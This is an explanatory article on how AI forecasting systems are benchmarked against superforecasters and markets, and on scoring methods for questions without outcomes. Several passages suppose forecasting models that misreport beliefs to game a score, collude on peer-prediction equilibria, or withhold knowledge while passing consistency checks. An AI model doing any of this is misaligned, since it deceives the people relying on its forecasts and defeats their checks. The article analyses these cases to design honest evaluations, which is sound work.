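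The highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on them and combines the forecasts of several models. The one-sided p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The record is too short to show whether any of these systems differs from the superforecasters in accuracy. The institute acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

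Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Harford reported the overall scores in a September newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public. These scores are on the Brier Index, which is not strictly proper but leaves the benchmark's rankings unchanged.

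Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to revise, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. The company cited research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

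Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint about old forecasts is sound, and the institute itself warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. On market questions, the comparison is between the superforecasters' lead over the 2024 markets and Cassi's lead over the 2026 markets. Cassi's lead was harder to achieve if markets have become more accurate since 2024. If superforecasters have also improved, perhaps by using AI themselves, the old figure understates their current skill.

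The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is weaker. ForecastBench uses the median of 39 superforecasters' answers, which removes much of their individual error, and AI systems also give only one forecast per market question. The result is therefore a fair comparison of single forecasts, though it is little evidence of what a team of superforecasters could do with a month of discussion. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

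### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.6. The first has the better Brier score by 0.07 when the event happens and the worse one by 0.13 when it does not, so its average lead is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

On a single question, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.0917, nine times its average. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.0917/√*n*. The lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for a clear result, when

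*n* = (2 × 0.0917/0.01)² = 336

For a true probability *p* and a rival whose reports are off by *d*, the same calculation gives 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the requirement to 1,344 questions, and an error of 0.02 raises it to 8,400. These numbers are optimistic, because with 336 questions the observed lead would still fall below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of a lead that large requires about 680 questions.

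By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Together, these count as much toward their overall score as the 521 resolved dataset questions. Over 57 questions, the forecaster who wrongly says 0.6 would score better about a quarter of the time.

Related questions make matters worse because their errors do not average out. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the leads on any two questions in a group have correlation *r*, the required number is multiplied by

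1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number required rises from 336 to about 940. With a correlation of 1, it rises to 3,360, because each group provides no more evidence than a single question. On ForecastBench, forecasters submit up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, differing only in their deadlines. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes/no contracts, because an event such as a basketball championship has one contract for each team. In both cases, the number of forecasts greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence.

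A single event can affect the outcomes of most questions in a benchmark. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a presidential election that influences many later political and economic questions. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each of 500 events has a probability of 0.9 if one party wins and 0.1 if the other does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster that assumes the first party will win reports 0.9 for every event, and averages 0.09 if it is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. Its expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but it has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin.

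Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no one event decides every result. Adding another 500 questions about the same election would not help. They leave open whether current models gamble on the outcome of such an event. But if many systems enter with different fixed opinions, the winner may simply be the one whose opinion turned out to be right.

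### What a score relative to the price measures

GPT-4.5 led other models on the tournament leaderboard in October 2025 partly because it copied market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying isn't necessarily dishonest, since a forecaster with nothing to add to the price should report it, but the accuracy then comes from the traders.

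Subtracting the market's Brier score shows what a forecaster has added. Let *m* be the price, *m* + *d* the forecast, and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score = *d*² − 2*d*(*y* − *m*)

A forecaster that copies the market price has *d* = 0 and scores zero. Any departure from the price adds *d*² to the score, and the forecaster can offset this only if its departures tend to be toward the outcome. Suppose the price is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.7. If 70% of such events happen, the forecaster beats the market by 0.01. If 60% happen, it loses by 0.01, and if 65% happen, the two tie. A reliably negative score, which means the forecaster beats the market, is therefore evidence that it had information missing from the price.

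A forecaster who only ties with the market price can still add information to it. In the tied example, averaging the forecast with the price would give 0.65, which scores 0.0025 better than either. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, looked for such contributions in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found almost none from frontier models and no increase as the models got larger, while superforecasters added far more. The superforecaster result comes from a single round, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

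### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus collected 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 572 entries and tested the 527 that had answered at least 50 such questions, excluding reference and dummy models. To estimate how much each entry's average score might vary by chance, Dominus recalculated it 2,000 times, each time using a new set of questions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from those the entry had answered. With so many entries, a few will look unusually good through luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

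| Forecaster | Brier score minus market's | 95% interval | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Price on the day forecasts were due | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Price given to entrants, ten days older | +0.0076 | | 70.9 |

The last two rows show a problem with the headline. Dominus writes that 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. An entry that copied the price it was given would score 0.0076 worse than the newer price and, with enough questions, would count among the 442. Dominus also compares the published index figures with the older price, and 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) are still at or below it. That comparison does not test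 whether each entry's shortfall could be luck.

The test also could not have found a lone winner, because with 2,000 draws its smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and with 527 entries the correction would accept that value only if at least six entries reached it. This limit did not affect the result, since Cassi's p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' of 0.017 were too high to pass in any case.

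Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard. Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, which probably makes all the intervals too narrow.

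A favourable mix of questions does not explain the superforecasters' lead. Forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the price is near 0.5, but adjusting for this changed the lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

Resemblance to the market price is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer. ForecastBench ran a more informative experiment, testing its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their index rose from 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%, to 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so the result does not apply to a system like Cassi's.

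Index figures can be compared only with others from the same date. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. The index adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to each relative score, and that average rose by 37%.

### Good forecasts that lose money

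Betting against the price is another way to test whether a forecaster knows more than the market. Prophet Arena does this by staking an imaginary dollar on every contract. It buys "yes" if the model's probability is high relative to the price, and "no" otherwise. A return of 1 breaks even. Yang and colleagues report these results for events up to October 2025:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Average return per dollar |
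|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5's Brier score was 0.003 better than the market's, a lead smaller than the margin of error of 0.006, but it would have lost nearly six cents on every dollar bet. Fees can also make the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to more than a dollar, so a bettor needs an advantage to break even.

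The two measures also reward different things. The Brier score depends on how close a forecast is to the outcome, while the bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. If a contract costs 50 cents and the event's true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.49 has an expected Brier score of 0.252 but leads to a "no" bet that returns an average of 80 cents per dollar staked. A forecast of 0.95 has a worse expected Brier score, 0.363, but leads to a "yes" bet that returns an average of $1.20 per dollar staked. Grok-4 ranked second of the five models on the Brier score but fourth on returns.

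Prophet Arena gave the models the current market prices along with the news, so GPT-5 could have come close to the market by copying those prices. Several models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market improved faster as new information arrived and was more accurate near the end. The models are now old, and 76% of the events were in sport, so the figures don't show how current systems would do in politics or economics.

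### Bots against people on Metaculus

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, as the Hindustan Times reported. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

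The ranking is weak evidence that AI now forecasts better than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted in July that a cup has only about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recorded the standings on 20 August, when AI systems were first, fourth and fifth. At least two of the top five places therefore switched between people and AI systems in the final sixteen days. The human entrants also may not have been the world's best forecasters.

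Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison in its FutureEval series, where ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, but the professionals answered only some of the questions in each season. The comparison score is the bot team's logarithmic score minus the professionals', multiplied by 100. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did.

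| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first five intervals come from Metaculus. The last follows from the p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in every season as a reason to doubt the July parity claim. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, which removed most of that support. The summer interval is still wide enough to allow a real advantage of several points for either side.

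The professionals did better in the individual rankings. In the summer season, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. With 274 bots competing, the bots had many more chances to get an outstanding score by luck, so this result suggests that the best human forecasters still had an edge over any single bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and the bots drew level with the professionals only when Metaculus limited the team to the best ten.

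### Leaks in tests on past events

Live contests take months, so developers often test models on events that have already happened. It is hard to hide later news from the models, and Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a developer in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model with no information about her health can deduce that the answer is "no" from the date of the test and the fact that the answer is already known.

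They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set needed no forecasting for the same reason. The remedy is to use only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test, whatever those answers turned out to be. In a third set, which a language model had written from news articles, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by picking up patterns in the wording.

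A date-restricted search can leak later information even when it returns no misdated articles. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently. The pages may have been old, but their ranking seemed to reflect what became important during the pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff can also mislead. GPT-4o's answers normally disclaimed knowledge of events after October 2023, but it described a meeting in November when the prompt gave it a later cutoff. Paleka and colleagues accept that the date could have been a guess based on earlier reports.

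These tests could not rule out shortcuts, but that does not show that any particular claim of human-level forecasting was false. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and the Metaculus contests avoid leaked answers by asking about events that have not yet happened. A system can still find other people's forecasts, so a benchmark meant to measure independent skill must compare the system with those forecasts.

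### Questions that the records leave out

These records measure accuracy on a narrow set of questions. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench's question bank, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and protest. Karger and colleagues sampled equally from each source to limit this imbalance, but the dataset questions still follow a few templates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* added in April 2026 that most of the questions resolved by then had the shortest deadlines.

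Skill at predicting rare events also does little to improve an average Brier score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 50 questions are about events with a 50% probability and another 50 are about events with a 5% probability. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. One that knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers its average score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores 0.099 and ranks higher, although someone worried about disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

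Forecasting skill may not transfer to questions about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year.

Forecasters who were right on other subjects may be using a method that fails for AI progress, such as starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly. But their errors about AI are closely related, since faster progress than expected makes many such forecasts wrong at once. Some experts therefore count them as a single mistake, in which case dozens of failed forecasts may be no stronger evidence of a faulty method than one.

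## Tests of grading methods for questions without an outcome yet

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, of which 60 will resolve by December and 40 are about the year 2040. Its score this year depends only on the 60. The honesty proofs apply to each of those, but the AI could report any probability for the other 40 without changing its score. It can tell which forecasts will count because each question states its deadline.

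If nobody will grade a question, even a slight stake in the answer can determine what a model reports. In the earlier example, a model that gained up to 0.2 Brier points by sounding confident reported 0.8 when its belief was 0.7. Without grading, it does best by reporting 1.

### Grading a random sample

A grader who can check only some of the answers can still keep the incentive for all of them. Suppose an AI forecasts which of 1,000 bridges will fail an inspection, and the town can afford to inspect 50. If the town picks the 50 at random after the AI has reported, each forecast has a probability *r* = 0.05 of counting, and

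expected Brier score = *r* × [*b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²]

where *b* is the AI's belief and *p* its report. Multiplying by *r* does not change the best report, so honesty is best for all 1,000 bridges.

The draw must not depend on the outcome or on the probability the AI reports. If the town inspected only bridges that the AI rated above 0.5, and the others added nothing to its score, an AI that believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a better score from reporting 0.5.

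Random grading also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly relative to any other incentive the model has. The model that gains from sounding confident reports 0.9 if half its forecasts count, and 1 if a third or fewer do. Dividing each score by *r* restores the original balance but makes the scores noisier, as it did for decisions made at random.

None of this helps with the questions about 2040, because they cannot count toward a score this year. A grader could promise to score them when they resolve, but in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues doubt that forecasters would wait years for payment or trust the system to last that long. Developers of a language model cannot wait either, because they need the scores during training.

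### Questions that can resolve early in only one way

Grading only the questions that have resolved so far rewards false reports, because before its deadline, a question such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve only as "yes".

Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions of this form. Each event has a 20% chance of happening before 2030, including a 5% chance of happening in the first year. After that year, about five questions have resolved, all of them "yes".

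| Report on every question | Average Brier score on the 5 resolved after a year | Average Brier score on all 100 after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

A forecaster who cares about the one-year score should report a probability of 1 on every question. This is the extreme case of the earlier problem with outcome weights, since "no" has a weight of zero. Questions such as whether a treaty will stay in force until 2030 have the opposite problem, because they can resolve early only as "no". Mixing the two kinds would not help, because a forecaster can tell them apart by their wording.

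Paleka and colleagues found early-resolved questions in published tests, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Writing questions from news articles can cause a similar bias, because newspapers seldom report that something failed to happen. They also write little about a company after it closes, so a test is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year, which would be zero.

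Selecting questions by deadline, as in tests on past events, means that "yes" and "no" answers enter the score at the same time, but scoring questions with long deadlines then takes years.

### Scoring forecasts of timing at a fixed cutoff

A grader can get some information sooner by asking when an event will happen. The forecaster gives a probability for every date, and the grader can check the early part of the forecast. Taggart and colleagues, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, worked out how to do this without favouring events that happen early.

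The test used the simulated products described earlier, whose time to failure has three random parts. In the table, the first three forecasters know the first two parts and differ only in how long they expect the third to last. Scores are in months, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | All failures known | Only failures in the first 4 months | Cutoff at 6 months | Cutoff at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
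| Correct about the third part | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Expects it to be half as long | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Expects it to be three times as long | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Knows only the first part | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |

About 21% of the products failed in the first four months. When the grader scored only those products, the forecaster whose predicted failure times were too early beat the correct one. A forecaster scores best under this method by reporting the distribution of failure times among products that fail before the cutoff, which makes every product look short-lived.

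The corrected score includes every product. For each moment *s* up to the cutoff, it takes the forecast probability that the product has failed by then and calculates the Brier score of that probability. It then adds these up over time:

score = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *y*(*s*))² d*s*, from 0 to the cutoff

Here *F*(*s*) is the forecast probability of failure by time *s*, and *y*(*s*) is 1 if the product has failed by then and 0 otherwise. A product that is still working at the cutoff counts as evidence against forecasts of early failure. Counting such products this way puts the correct forecaster first again, as the last two columns of the table show.

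The repair works only for beliefs about the time before the cutoff. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. At the end of 2028 the grader can score the 10%, but any number from 10% to 100% for 2040 would get the same score. The choice of cutoff can also change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. The forecaster that expected the third part to last too long scored better than the one that knew only the first part when the cutoff was six months, but worse when it was twelve.

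The method works for only some summaries of a forecast. Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader can properly score a forecaster's median date at a cutoff, but not the average date. The average depends on how late the latest dates are, and outcomes before the cutoff give no information about that.

### Consistency checks

A grader can also look for contradictions between a forecaster's answers before the questions resolve. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed them for probability forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024).

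In the paper's main example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A bettor trading at those prices could sell two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and one paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins.

The contradiction also guarantees a worse score. If one of the two parties must win, forecasts of 0.6 for each have a total logarithmic score of ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −1.427. Forecasts of 0.5 for each would total −1.386, which is better by 0.041 whichever party wins. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the largest score improvement that someone could guarantee without knowing the outcomes. They count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if this improvement is at least 0.01, which is about what forecasts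 of 0.5 and 0.6 would give here.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" defined ten kinds of check on a forecaster's probabilities. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. The study tested eight language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, on questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. Once the questions had resolved, it compared each forecaster's violations of the checks with its Brier score.

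| Check | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability of one event | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |

A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations had worse Brier scores. A second measure compares a violation with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulation. Its combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

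The check on conditional probabilities was the most informative, while some of the others were useless or misleading on the news questions. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, because the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The sample of models was small, and all of them are now old.

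Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. If an event has a probability of 0.1, a forecaster that gives it 0.9 and its opposite 0.1 passes the check that the two add up to 1, but has an expected Brier score of 0.73. A forecaster that reports 0.1 and 0.95 fails the check, even though its expected score is much better, averaging 0.091. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. An AI that was withholding knowledge could also pass all of them by reporting what a less informed but consistent forecaster would believe.

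A violation does not show which forecast to correct, either. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The paper argues for using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to help decide how to revise them.

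Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This reduced violations of the consistency checks they had targeted, but it did not reliably reduce other violations or improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Training a model on outcomes seems more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such training made a model's forecasts more consistent, although it did not reward consistency.

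*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the consistency of forecasts across whole sets of related events and found that it depended strongly on how the grader asked for the forecasts. The models also differed more in consistency than in accuracy, so a large difference in consistency may correspond to only a small difference in accuracy.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

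When a question has no outcome yet, a grader can compare what different people or AI systems report. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a report for how well it predicts another participant's report.

Witkowski and colleagues use the example of a biased coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with the two biases equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and report the result. Someone who saw heads should think that the other person saw heads with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who saw tails should put that probability at 0.32.

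The grader turns a report of "heads" into a forecast of 0.68 that the other person will say "heads", and a report of "tails" into a forecast of 0.32. It then scores that forecast against the other person's report using the Brier score, where lower is better. If the other person is honest, someone who saw heads expects a score of 0.218 for reporting "heads" and 0.347 for reporting "tails". Each person therefore does best by reporting honestly if the other does, and the scores can be calculated without knowing the coin's bias.

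Both people always saying "heads" is also an equilibrium. Each then scores (1 − 0.68)² = 0.102, which is better than the 0.218 they expect from being honest, and neither can gain by being the only one to switch to "tails". According to Witkowski and colleagues, the evidence on whether people exploit such equilibria is mixed. Copies of one language model might settle on the same answer more easily than people do.

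Peer prediction also requires the grader to know the 0.68 and 0.32. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking everyone a second question, which is what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

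Suppose many people each flip the coin once, and it favours heads. About 80% say "heads" and predict that 68% of people will say so, while the other 20% say "tails" and predict 32%. The average predicted share for "heads" is 58%, so that answer scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about +0.31. "Tails" scores −0.62. Someone who saw heads thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the coin favours heads, so they expect to score +0.13 for saying "heads" and −0.43 for "tails".

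The truth serum also relies on the others being honest and on everyone starting with the same beliefs about the coin. Both methods encourage people to reveal what they observed. If everyone had seen the same misleading sign, their honest reports would earn good scores and still support the wrong conclusion.

### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

A proxy scoring rule applies a similar idea to probabilities. In place of the outcome, it uses an estimate of the probability, called the proxy:

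proxy score = (report − proxy)²

Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. If the forecaster is unsure what the proxy will be, its best report is the average value it expects the proxy to have. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability even if individual proxies are too high or too low.

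The average of other people's forecasts is an obvious proxy, but it is often too close to 0.5. In the coin example, suppose two people who both saw heads forecast the next flip. Each honestly reports 0.68, so the average is 0.68. Someone who knew about both flips would say 0.76. Witkowski and colleagues therefore extremize the average forecast *m*, moving it closer to 0 or 1:

proxy = *m*^*α* / (*m*^*α* + (1 − *m*)^*α*)

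Setting *α* to 1 leaves the average unchanged, and in the coin example an *α* of 1.56 gives the correct 0.76. The right *α* depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people had seen the same flip, 0.68 would already be correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

One test of the proxy scoring method used a year of the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical forecasts, with 426 people, 98 questions and an *α* of 2 chosen from earlier seasons. For pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, it measured how often each score would identify the better one. With 30 questions, the ordinary Brier score was right an estimated 82% of the time and the proxy score 73%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better. With more questions, it improved more slowly than the Brier score and seemed to level off lower, which suggests that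 the proxy was somewhat biased.

Hege and Kutyniok (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*. They scored each model against an extremized combination of the other models' forecasts, using existing data on questions that had since resolved. The proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores, predicted the models' later performance almost as well, and were substantially less noisy over time.

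The results depended on the method of combining the forecasts. Simple means and medians could perform poorly. The best method converted each probability to log odds, averaged those, and then extremized the result by moving it further from 0.5. For example, forecasts of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 have a mean of 0.83, but averaging their log odds gives 0.92, even before extremizing. This method gives very confident forecasts more weight than a simple mean does, which helps if the confident models have better evidence.

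Proxy scores are less noisy because they do not depend on chance outcomes. Suppose each event has a probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always reports 0.7 while another always reports 0.6. With Brier scores based on actual outcomes, the first forecaster's average lead reaches two standard errors after 336 questions. With a proxy of 0.7, the first forecaster leads by 0.01 on every question. But if the proxy is always 0.6, the second forecaster leads by 0.01 on every question, and more questions would make the grader more confident in the wrong ranking.

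### When one model is right and the others are wrong

Proxy scoring is weakest when one forecaster has information the others lack. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9. One model has found the evidence for this and reports 0.9, while nine others report 0.2. The table uses Hege and Kutyniok's kind of proxy, with *α* set to 2.

| Model | Report | Proxy from the other nine | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
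|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Each of the others | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.58 |

The proxy score ranks the best forecaster last by a wide margin. If developers used it as a training reward, the informed model would score highest by reporting 0.06, so training would teach it to give a forecast that doesn't reflect what it found. The rule is not proper here because the proxy is far from the true probability.

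If the tenth model had missed the evidence too, all ten would report 0.2 and have a proxy score of 0.02, and the mistake could not be detected from the scores. Such shared errors are likely because language models are trained on much of the same text. Shared evidence also makes extremizing riskier, since forecasts from ten models that have read the same article are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

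A later forecast could replace the other models as the proxy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event in 2040 a probability of 0.3, and expects that a year from now a better-informed forecaster will report 0.6 with probability one third and 0.15 otherwise. The expected report is 0.3, so the honest forecast has the best expected score. Yearly forecasts could each be graded against the next until the event resolved. But if the later forecaster always reports 0.1 too high, a forecast of 0.4 today has the best expected score. A developer training a model now would have to trust every later forecaster.

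### What agreement on resolved questions supports

Both consistency checks and proxy scores did reasonably well on questions that had resolved. This supports using them to estimate, before outcomes are known, which models will do well on similar questions. For example, a developer could use them to notice within a day that an update had made a model's forecasts worse, then wait for outcomes to confirm it.

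The evidence is much weaker for questions beyond what the other forecasters know. The overall correlation can be high even if one model was right and the rest were wrong on a few questions, which are the ones where a more knowledgeable AI would be most useful. The tests also covered only questions that people could write clearly and settle within a limited time. Nobody knows whether the other models' combined forecast is equally unbiased for events in 2040 or for unanswered scientific questions.

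Researchers could test part of this on questions whose answers they already know. They could give one model an important document, withhold it from the others, and measure how much that model's proxy score drops when it uses the document correctly. Repeating the test with more obscure documents would show how quickly the method fails as knowledge becomes less widely shared. The test could not cover knowledge the researchers lack, because they would have no document to hand out and no answer to check the forecasts against.
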